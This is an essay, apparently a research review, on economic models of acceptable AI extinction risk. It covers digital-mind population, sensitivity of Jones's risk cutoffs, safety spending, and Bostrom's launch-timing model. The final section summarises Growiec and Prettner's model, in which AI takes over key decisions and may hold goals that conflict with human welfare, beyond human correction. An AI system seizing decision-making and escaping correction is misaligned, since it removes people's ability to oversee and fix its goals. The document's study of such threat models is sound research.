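How many AI systems will exist, and how fast their number will grow, are empirical questions that people can answer by counting computers and copies. Whether those systems have experiences is also a factual question, but no accepted test can settle it. Whether their welfare should count, and how much compared with a human's, is a moral question that evidence about hardware cannot settle.

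The moral answer has a large effect on n_ai. Suppose a population of 8.3 billion humans grows by 0.3% a year and a population of one million digital minds grows by 40%. If the minds count for nothing, n_ai is 0.3%. If each counts as much as a human, they outweigh humanity after 27 years, and n_ai approaches 40%. Giving each mind a thousandth of a human's weight postpones this by only 21 years. Long-run growth therefore depends far more on whether digital minds count at all than on how much they count.

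By comparison, the rival projections for 2100 differ by 0.2 percentage points a year. Ending all deaths would add about one point, and matching the Hutterites' record would add about three. Better demographic data could not make up for leaving the moral question unanswered. That question matters less if nobody ever builds digital minds that could have welfare, or if the law keeps their number small.

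People who agree that digital minds should be counted may still disagree about how to count them. A company might run one AI model in a million conversations at once, which could be one mind or a million. Caviola and Saad quote a respondent who thought that today's language models might have experiences scattered in small amounts across many brief moments. Another suggested that all the computers running a model might share a single, very important experience. This problem affects growth rates less than totals, since counting every conversation as half a mind halves the total but doesn't change its growth rate. But if a company doubles the number of conversations while running the same number of models, the population doubles if each conversation is a mind and stays the same if each model is.

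The decision about who counts also changes g_ai. For example, output might grow by 30% a year and the number of digital minds by 40%, while the number of humans stays constant. If only humans count and they consume a constant share of output, their consumption per person grows by 30% a year. If digital minds count too, consumption per person eventually falls by about 7% a year, because the number of minds grows faster than output. In Hanson's 2001 model of machine intelligence, the economy also grows rapidly while consumption per mind falls as fast as computer prices. A modeller who takes a high g_ai from human incomes and a high n_ai from the number of copies is combining two different populations, and will make the future look far better than it would under either definition.

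Jones's measure of welfare also works badly for such minds. With a gamma of 2, a digital mind whose computer and electricity cost $1,000 a year would score −33, far worse than being dead, even if it enjoyed its existence, so adding more copies would make the future worse by that formula. The experts in the survey disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. Until someone answers that question, a large n_ai could be a reason either for or against adopting AI.

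A planner who counted digital minds could not value human extinction at zero, as Jones does, if AI systems with good lives survived it.

### Values for each definition of population

A single value for n_ai would hide these choices, so the table gives values for three definitions of population. The survey row adds the median answers to today's 8.3 billion humans, and nearly all of its growth comes in the second half of the decade.

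| Who counts | Yearly growth (n_ai) | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | −0.8% at first | death rates stay as they are | estimate |
| People alive today | 0% | nobody dies | stipulation |
| All humans | 0.1% to 0.3% on average until 2100 | AI does not change births or deaths | estimate |
| All humans | 1.6% at first, then falling | nobody dies and the birth rate starts at today's level | stipulation applied to measured births |
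| All humans | −2.3% in the long run | couples have one child each, at 30 | stipulation |
| All humans | 4% | the whole world matches the fastest natural growth on record | stipulation based on a record |
| All humans | about 10% | artificial wombs and machines that raise children | stipulation |
| Humans and digital minds | about 60% for ten years | the survey's median answers, with a first digital mind by 2040 | expert judgement, and a stipulation that digital minds count |
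| Humans and digital minds | approaching 40% to 100% for some decades | digital minds multiply as fast as hardware and software allow | stipulation |
| Humans and digital minds | close to 0% eventually | energy and materials run short | estimate from physical limits |

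## Sensitivity analysis: which unknowns change the decision

Published estimates of growth after transformative AI range from almost zero to infinite, and estimates of population growth depend on who counts as a person. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see which ones change its answer. An input that barely affects the answer does not need a better estimate, even if its value is heavily disputed.

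In Jones's baseline, AI raises growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, 1% of people die each year with or without AI, and gamma is 2. These values give a risk cutoff of 4.9%.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others at baseline. Jones published the results for infinite growth, the halved death rate and gammas of 3 and 1.01. The rest follow from the same equation.

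| Input | Baseline | New value | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% | 5% | 3.2% |
| Growth with AI | 10% | 30% | 6.3% |
| Growth with AI | 10% | infinite | 7.1% |
| Yearly death rate with AI | 1% | 0.5% | 29.0% |
| Gamma | 2 | 3 | 1.9% |
| Gamma | 2 | 1.5 | 10.3% |
| Gamma | 2 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Discount rate minus birth rate | 1% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 | 4.5 | 6.3% |

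Growth above 10% makes little difference because utility is bounded, and 10% growth already brings welfare to 341.7 out of a possible 350. Slower growth matters more, since at 2.5% a year, Jones and Tonetti's slower case, the cutoff for extinction risk is only 0.8%. For growth rates from 2.5% to infinity, the rate can therefore change the decision only for someone who puts the extinction risk between about 1% and 7%.

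A lower death rate has a much larger effect because it raises the ceiling, by giving people more years of life instead of more consumption in the years they already had. Halving the death rate lifts the ceiling from 350 to 467. If growth is already 10%, halving the death rate is worth about 19 extra years at today's American standard of living for each person now alive, while going from 10% growth to infinite growth is worth 1.4 years.

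Jones describes mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", because a person loses the rest of their life whether they die of heart disease or in a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the yearly extinction risk is δ and the yearly risk of dying from anything else is m, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters. In Jones's simple example, there is no discounting, the same number of people are born each year, and each lives for a fixed time. If AI doubles the length of every life, the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, since a 50% chance of living twice as long gives the same expected years of life. The baseline gives 29% because the extra years come late and discounting reduces their value.

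This result depends on AI being the only way to get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine, or narrow AI that poses no extinction risk, could also halve the death rate, welfare without the dangerous AI would be 438 instead of 325, and the cutoff would fall back to 4.3%. Evidence that people could live for 200 years therefore justifies a large gamble only if they need the dangerous technology to do so.

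### How much curvature matters

When gamma is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, and welfare is

U = 6 / (ρ − n) + g / (ρ − n)²,

where ρ − n is the discount rate minus population growth, 2% in the baseline. This gives 350 without AI and 550 with it, for a cutoff of 36%. Growth of 30% raises the cutoff to 67%, and infinite growth raises it to 100%. The growth rate is unimportant only if gamma is well above 1.

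Estimates of gamma differ. Harsimony puts the measured value at around 1.5, which gives a cutoff of 10.3%. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gets a lower range from studies of how much more people pay for safety as they become richer. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a life by about γ + 1/v per cent, where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The studies find a rise of 0.5% to 1%, which implies a gamma of about 0.3 to 0.8 if v is 6. A gamma of 2 would imply a rise of nearly 2.2%, more than twice the studies' highest figure of 1%.

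With a gamma of 0.8, growth of 5% gives a cutoff of 34%, and growth of 10% makes the sum of future welfare infinite. So g_ai matters a great deal to anyone who accepts Lashkari's range.

But these studies compare people at incomes that exist today. The models depend on the value of consumption when people are hundreds of times richer, which nobody has observed. Jones prefers a gamma above 1 partly because lower values lead the planner to accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Many people would share that objection, but it means that Jones chose one of the model's inputs partly because of the result it produces.

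### Giving more weight to the future

Jones found that a planner who cares more about future generations takes less risk with their existence only if AI does not change the death rate. The table gives the cutoffs for a singularity in which consumption is infinite from the first day, with a gamma of 2.

| Discount rate minus birth rate | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
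| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

In the second row, births add people slightly faster than discounting reduces the weight of their welfare. If AI does not change the death rate, lower discounting makes extinction worse because the lost future counts for more, and the cutoff falls by more than half. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91.2%, and it is still 91.0% with a gamma of 3.

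Adding the death rate to each figure in the first column explains the jump. The combined weight of everyone alive shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% a year with it. Summed over all future years, that weight is about 182 times the first year's (1/0.0055) without AI and 2,000 times (1/0.0005) with it. The future with AI therefore counts for 11 times as much, so a one-in-eleven chance of it is about as good as the certainty of a future without AI.

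Jones chose −0.45% because the sum becomes infinite at −0.5%. The 91.2% therefore reflects how close the inputs are to that point more than it reflects moderate concern for the future. If the discount and birth rates are equal, the cutoff is 52%.

### Replacing the death rate with population growth

With Jones's fixed birth rate, halving the death rate also permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point. The formula contains only the growth rate, so it gives the same answer whether people live longer or have more children. To let AI change births as well, Harsimony replaced births minus deaths with a single population growth rate, n.

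For a singularity, Jones's equation then becomes

1 − δ* = (ρ − n_ai) / (ρ − n₀) − [1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)] × (ρ − n_ai) / (ρ − n₀ + (γ − 1)g₀),

where δ* is the risk cutoff, so 1 − δ* is the lowest acceptable chance of survival. The subscript 0 marks growth rates without AI. With v at 6, gamma at 2, g₀ at 2% and ρ − n₀ at 2%, this simplifies to

1 − δ* = (ρ − n_ai) / 0.02 − (1/7) × (ρ − n_ai) / 0.04.

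| Extra population growth from AI | ρ − n_ai | First term | Second term | Lowest acceptable chance of survival | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 1.000 | 0.071 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 points | 1.5% | 0.750 | 0.054 | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| 1 point | 1% | 0.500 | 0.036 | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 2 points | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Each additional percentage point of population growth adds 46 points to the cutoff. Harsimony's settings give 52% for a one-point increase, close to the figure in the table. Increasing population growth by 0.05 points would raise the baseline cutoff as much as increasing consumption growth from 10% to infinity.

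With two extra percentage points of growth, population grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks the weight of each person's welfare. Every future year then counts as much as the present one, so total future welfare is infinite. The planner prefers any chance of infinite welfare to a certain but finite amount, and so accepts any risk below 100%.

The formula itself stops working past this point. At three extra points it gives a cutoff of 146%, which is meaningless, as harsimony noticed.

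Under bounded utility, the economic growth rate that economists argue about matters little once it reaches about 10%, but a small change in population growth can decide the result if AI causes it. If the population grows 0.2 percentage points faster only with AI, the baseline cutoff rises from 4.9% to 14.6%. If it grows 0.2 points faster both with and without AI, the cutoff falls only to 4.7%. Demographers also disagree by about 0.2 points about population growth over the rest of the century, but most of that disagreement is about trends that would exist with or without AI, so it has little effect on the cutoff.

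AI could also reduce population growth. A permanent reduction of slightly more than 0.1 percentage points would make the baseline planner refuse AI even if it carried no risk of extinction. Few people would accept that conclusion. It follows from adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, which makes a small permanent reduction in population growth outweigh a great improvement in the lives of those who exist.

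The cutoff also depends on whether the change lasts forever. If AI adds two percentage points to population growth for 50 years and growth then returns to its old rate, the population ends up 2.7 times as large as it would have been, and the cutoff is 53.6% instead of 100%. A temporary rise can still have an extreme effect if it is large enough. In the survey of experts on digital minds, the median answers implied that ten years after the first digital mind, such minds would match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans. If each unit of that capacity counted as much as an infinitely rich person, the cutoff would be about 99%, even with no further growth relative to the world without AI.

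### What changing one input at a time can miss

The table of discount and death rates shows why testing inputs separately can mislead. Less discounting alone lowers the 7.1% cutoff by 4 points, and halving the death rate alone raises it by 23. Adding these effects suggests a cutoff of about 26% when both changes are made, but the correct figure is 91%.

The two inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses geometry to explain the problem with varying one input at a time. If a model has two uncertain inputs, every combination of them is a point in a square. Moving one input at a time from the centre traces a cross and never reaches the corners, where both inputs are extreme. With three inputs the square becomes a cube, and all the points tested lie within a sphere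 that fills about half of it. With ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers published between 2012 and 2017 in 19 fields, and found that 42% had failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. Testing inputs separately is adequate only for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Jones's formula is not linear, because it divides by ρ − n.

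Variance-based methods, which measure how widely a model's answers spread, change all the inputs together. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if people learned that input's true value:

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y).

Here y is the model's output and V(y) is its variance. E(y | x_i) is the average output when input x_i has a particular value and all the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot as x_i changes, x_i is important by itself.

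The first-order index leaves out interactions between inputs. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2022) explains that the total-order index adds every interaction that involves the input. It measures the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if people knew every other input. Modelers can safely fix an input at a single value if its total-order index is near zero.

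The four cutoffs for a singularity give a small example. If the two discount settings are equally likely, and so are the two death rates, the average cutoff is 33%, and their variance divides as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Death rate alone | 63% |
| Discounting alone | 16% |
| Interaction between them | 21% |

The total-order index is 84% for the death rate and 37% for discounting. These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Discounting contributes to more than a third of the variance, though it looked unimportant when it changed the cutoff by only 4 points.

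Estimating these indices for models with many inputs requires computer simulations, and Puy and colleagues compared eight ways of doing it. With any method, the modeller still has to choose the range for each input, and the results depend on that choice. Population would look unimportant if the range for its growth stopped at 0.1 extra points, but it would dominate almost everything else if the range reached two points. The methods also can't test an assumption that the modeller never changes, such as growth continuing at a constant rate forever.

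### How much to spend on safety

The choice of ranges has a large effect on the safety budgets that Jones calculated in 2025. If each of N people spends x on safety, the remaining extinction risk in that model is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ (phi) is the share of it that money could ever remove. Alpha (α) measures how effective the spending is. Jones chooses its value by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if people spent a year's GDP on safety. In the baseline, that spending lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's August 2025 slides.

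Since nobody knows these numbers, Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges below. Every value in a range was equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0 to 99% |
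| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Jones then reran the simulations twice, with a different change each time.

| Version | Average best budget | Simulations with no spending | Simulations with at least 1% of GDP |
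|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0 to 2%, no weight on future generations | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Same risk, some weight on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of 0 to 10%, no weight on future generations | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Widening the range of risks from 0–2% to 0–10% makes the average budget more than 2.5 times as large, even with no new evidence about AI. Running 10 million simulations almost eliminates random sampling error, but it cannot correct a poorly chosen range. The 0–2% range excludes the median estimates of 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in the survey Jones cites.

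The 8.1% is also an average of the best budgets in different worlds, each calculated as if people knew which world they were in. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which world it is in, and the best single budget may be higher or lower than 8.1%.

The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), concludes more weakly in its abstract that most of the combinations considered justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. This matches the 65% of simulations in the first row. An article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school repeats the average of slightly more than 8% and the result of zero in about a third of cases. Jones told Gilson he could not give the exact right number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

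However, the budgets in the March 2025 draft look too high by Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $134,000 each, and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 to each person. The draft appears to treat an amount worth 60% of one year's GDP as 60% of GDP in each of the ten years.

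Counting the cost in all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best budget for a 1% risk then falls to zero, as it would in most simulations in the first row. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%. The best budget is 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. In the draft, risks of 0.5% and 1% lead to those same budgets.

A smaller budget is easier to defend. In his slides, Jones says that spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of American GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 per American. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. In Jones's baseline, it lowers the risk by only about 0.001 points. But that figure comes from an assumption about what a full year's GDP would achieve, and the first $100 billion might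 pay for the most useful research. The case for this budget therefore depends more on how much the first safety projects can reduce the risk than on the exact size of the risk.

The value of life is also uncertain. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimated the value implied by American spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier roughly calculated that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the corresponding figure in Jones's model. At that value, the best safety budget is zero even in the original baseline.

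Chevalier does not conclude that people's lives are worth so little, and accepts Jones's main point that society should invest much more in reducing the risk from AI. Governments may spend too little on asteroids because the public finds small probabilities hard to judge, or because each country hopes that another will pay. Or people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Actual spending is consistent with all three explanations, so it is weak evidence about which value to use.

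### Which unknowns are worth studying

Saltelli and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis to find the inputs that contribute most to a model's uncertainty, so that researchers can collect more information about them. But an input can cause a large spread in the model's answers without changing what people should do. If someone is sure that the extinction risk is 1%, their choice is the same whether the cutoff is 20% or 60%.

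Economists measure how useful research is to a decision by its value of information, which is how much better people expect to do if they learn the results before choosing. This value is zero if they would make the same choice whatever the results.

Suppose the extinction risk is 10% and the other baseline inputs hold. Refusing AI is worth 325 and adopting it is worth 0.9 × 341.7, or 307.5, so the planner refuses. Now suppose there is an even chance that AI would halve the death rate. If it does, adopting AI is worth 0.9 × 458, or 412. The average of the two cases is 360, so a planner who has to choose immediately should adopt AI. A planner who could find out first would adopt AI only if it halved the death rate, and would otherwise refuse, getting 325 instead of 307.5. This raises the average to about 369. The gain of nearly 9 is the value of the information, equal to about a year and a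 half of life per person at today's standard of living.

The table repeats this calculation for other unknowns, with the two values in each row equally likely.

| Unknown | Possible values | Value of knowing first, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% or infinite | nothing |
| Extinction risk | 1% or 19% | 1.1 years of life |
| Death rate with AI | 1% or 0.5% | 1.5 years of life |
| Extra population growth from AI | none or 1 point | 1.5 years of life |

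Learning whether growth will be 10% or infinite is worth nothing here, because the planner refuses AI in both cases. At an extinction risk of 6%, the decision would depend on growth, but knowing growth in advance would be worth only about a third of a year because the two choices are nearly equal in value. Population growth affects the cutoff more than the death rate does, but information about either is worth the same. In both cases, the information helps only by preventing people from adopting AI when the benefit they hoped for will not appear.

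Research also takes time. If AI is safe, each person in the baseline loses the equivalent of about 40 days of life when AI is postponed by a year, or about six months if AI would halve the death rate. In the example with the uncertain death rate, waiting up to about nine years for the answer would be worthwhile.

Some unknowns would remain without a reliable estimate however long we waited. Trials of narrow medical AI could show whether machines can find treatments that extend life, and safety research can improve estimates of the extinction risk. But we may learn how many children people want in a much richer world only after they live in it, and no experiment can establish whether a larger population is better.

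## Comparing models that answer the same question

Two models can use similar numbers and still give very different advice because their equations differ. Harsimony's 2024 post contains a small example. With population growing 1% a year without AI and 2% with it, four versions of the model accept these extinction risks:

| Version | How it treats population | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's original | AI changes only the death rate | 30% |
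| Population growth | AI can also change the birth rate | 52% |
| Logarithmic | each doubling of population adds the same value | 36% |
| More risk-averse | each doubling adds less than the one before, up to a ceiling | 8% |

The 30% figure matches Jones's result when AI halves the death rate, which adds half a percentage point to population growth. The 52% figure assumes an increase of a full point. These two versions use the same equation and differ mainly in one input. Only the logarithmic and more risk-averse versions change the structure.

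### How the unit of population changes the answer

In Jones's formula, twice as many people are twice as good, so the cutoff rises in a straight line with population growth until it passes 100%. Harsimony wanted a planner who would gamble less for the sake of extra people, and replaced the number of people with its logarithm:

ln N_t = nt + ln N₀.

The idea comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that maximises the expected logarithm of a gambler's wealth. A Kelly bettor never stakes everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Harsimony hoped to get the same protection against ruin, but extinction has a value of zero in the model instead of minus infinity, which removes the protection. A planner who applied the logarithm to an extinct population would refuse any risk of extinction.

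Harsimony also set the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra, reasoning that shifting a utility function makes no difference. That is true if every outcome shifts by the same amount, but here extinction stays at zero while the value of every other future changes. Since ln 1 is 0, today's population has the same value as extinction, and the future has value only because the population grows.

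The effect can be tested by holding consumption the same with and without AI. The value of the future is then proportional to n/ρ² + ln N₀/ρ. The table uses a discount rate of 3% and assumes AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%.

| How today's 8.3 billion people enter the formula | Value without AI | Value with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| as 1 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 50% |
| as 8.3 (billions) | 81.7 | 92.8 | 12% |
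| as 8.3 billion (single people) | 772 | 784 | 1.4% |

The three rows describe the same world. With Jones's other baseline values and infinite consumption, the first row's cutoff becomes 53%, so harsimony's 36% probably reflects some other setting in the code. The last row's cutoff becomes about 10%.

The more risk-averse version gives population its own curvature, as gamma does for consumption, so extra people can add only limited value. When harsimony started from today's population, further growth added almost nothing, and the lowest acceptable chance of survival stayed at 92% however fast the population grew. The remaining 8% is roughly the risk that consumption alone would justify, since infinite consumption with no credit for extra people gives a cutoff of 8.6% at a 3% discount rate.

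Much of the gap between 36% and 8% comes from the starting number, so the gap does not measure the effect of greater caution about population. Anyone who uses a logarithm here has to decide which population would be no better than extinction, and the algebra does not determine that choice.

### Growth without AI and the option to pause

A model's answer also depends on the options it gives the planner. When Houlden let the economy in Jones's simple version grow by 2% a year without AI, the planner ran AI for less time, and in one case stopped using it altogether. The change mattered much less when AI brought very fast growth, because 2% a year is then a poor substitute.

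Houlden also let the planner pause for six months. AI raises growth to 30% with a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and the pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when utility curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In most other cases, it reduced welfare because it delayed the growth.

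Curvature matters because it limits how long the planner uses AI. With a gamma of 2, the planner in Jones's stopping rule runs this AI for about five years, at a total risk of just under 5%. Cutting that total risk by a tenth removes only half a percentage point. A planner with less curvature runs AI for decades, so the benefit of a lower yearly risk adds up over more years.

Finally, Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, and assumed that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by about 10% or 20%. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. The original results favoured a pause in only a few cases.

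In August 2025 Houlden announced that the code behind these results contained an error. It had found local optima, which are better than nearby options but not necessarily the best overall, instead of global ones. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed. The equations and inputs were the same, so some differences between published models may be due entirely to programming errors.

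Houlden's pause also works by assumption. Waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research.

### Counting only people now alive

The planners in these models care about future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and asks how long they can expect to live. On this view, building superintelligence resembles risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

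The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, people live longer on average as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below 97%. If AI adds only 20 years, the cutoff is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

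These two figures give a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years are worth 18.2 years of life today and the 1,400 years are worth 32.6. The cutoff then falls from 97% to 44%. If AI adds only 20 years, it falls from 33% to 15%.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting costs lives, because about 170,000 people die every day. His equations for the best launch date reduce to a simple rule, which is to launch once the extinction risk has fallen to

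(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%), m₁ is the rate with it (0.07%), ρ is the discount rate and r is how fast the risk falls. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
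| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15 years | 23% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Without discounting, safety progress favours an early launch if it is very slow, because waiting is nearly useless, or very fast, because the safety work is soon done. Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries people hope to gain by more than it reduces the value of the decades they already expect. In the first row, a 3% discount rate changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year delay.

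The effect of discounting reverses if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. If it is infinitely better and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.1 years without discounting but 3.6 years with it, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, and slows again after they have solved the easier problems. For many inputs, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If other medicine greatly slowed ageing, a delay of up to 50 years might make sense. He warns that a badly run pause could push research into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban, and he does not present the results as policy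 advice.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations and measures people's interests almost entirely by their own well-being, when many people also want humanity to continue. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper does not discuss.

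Bostrom replied to similar criticism online that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that working out its implications is still useful because it may be part of a better view. He added that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

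The model's own arithmetic supports the critics' view of how much this matters. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue at today's size for another 25,800 years, about a tenth as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed, and that those future lives count as much as present ones. If superintelligence threatens that future but does not improve it, the cutoff falls from 97% to 5%.

Even a small concern for later generations delays the launch. One forum commenter tested what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the undiscounted wait grows from 9 years to about 22, and the risk at launch drops from 32% to 16%.

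Another objection is based on a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. By that measure, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The commenter who pointed this out considered the killing horrific and the gamble worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance, and noted that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The commenter answered that the same trade appears in the later models at lower risks.

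That commenter also suspected that following the model would never lead to a launch. If the optimal wait is three years today, it might still be three years next year for the people alive then. But the wait gets shorter as long as safety research progresses, because the risk falls toward the level at which people should launch, and that level does not depend on the starting risk.

A stronger objection is that the paper never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch. The 97% figure depends on superintelligence being the only way to reach 1,400 years, just as Jones's high cutoffs depend on AI being the only way to halve the death rate.

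### When standing still is also dangerous

Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no extinction risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) assume instead that people already have dangerous technology. They ask which rate of technological progress gives humanity the best chance of surviving in the long run.

In the simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a yearly risk of 0.1%. The chance of a catastrophe is 9.5% if this takes 100 years, and 4.9% if humanity moves twice as fast. If a society stopped at this stage to be safe, the chance would approach 100% over time.

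Faster progress helps only if later technology is safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan said that humanity is in a "time of perils" that could pass. An earlier paper by Aschenbrenner modeled this view economically. In the model, people can already destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. As they get richer, they give up more consumption for protection. The yearly risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

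According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that consumption causes the danger in this earlier model, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem. In it, better technology directly raises the risk unless people pay to reduce it.

The result is different for risks that come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If an experiment has a fixed chance of killing everyone, doing it earlier does not change the total risk, and never doing it removes the risk. Jones's one-time risk from AI is of this kind. According to a passage from the newest version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, faster growth increases the total risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. For example, suppose ten experiments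 are done one a year, with a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 1% in total. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, doing them in five years carries a total risk of about 2%.

The argument also applies to technology as a whole. Speeding up everything equally brings vaccines forward along with engineered viruses, but speeding up AI alone might bring its dangers forward without the defences against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which accelerating one technology, while protective measures improve at their old pace, lowers the chance of survival to zero. Their work is therefore a better argument against general stagnation than against a pause on AI. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth would increase both consumption and safety.

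### Fast growth only after a takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, connect growth and danger in another way. They argue that human decisions would hold back an otherwise automated economy, so growth can explode only if AI takes over the important decisions. People would then be unable to correct a mistake. Four probabilities determine the risk of doom:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives
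- p₂, that it takes over
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start
- p₄, that initially good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them

Together they give

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the risk is 19% and the chance of a takeover that goes well is about 6%. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three probabilities are 30%, 30% and 50%, the risk is about 20%, but the chance of a good takeover is over 10%. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree considerably about the chance of a good takeover.

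Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner should accept. With a discount rate of 3% and growth rising from 1.75% to 30%, the highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a gamma of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a gamma of 2. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their results table lists it as the fraction 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With a gamma of 1.5, the planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At this discount rate, a year that far away has 0.3% of this year's weight.

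The cutoffs for a gamma above 1 are far below Jones's because of the value placed on life, not because of the takeover. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at $40,000 a year. Jones derives $250,000 per year of life from the values American regulators use. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the same equation gives a cutoff of 16% instead of 0.28%.

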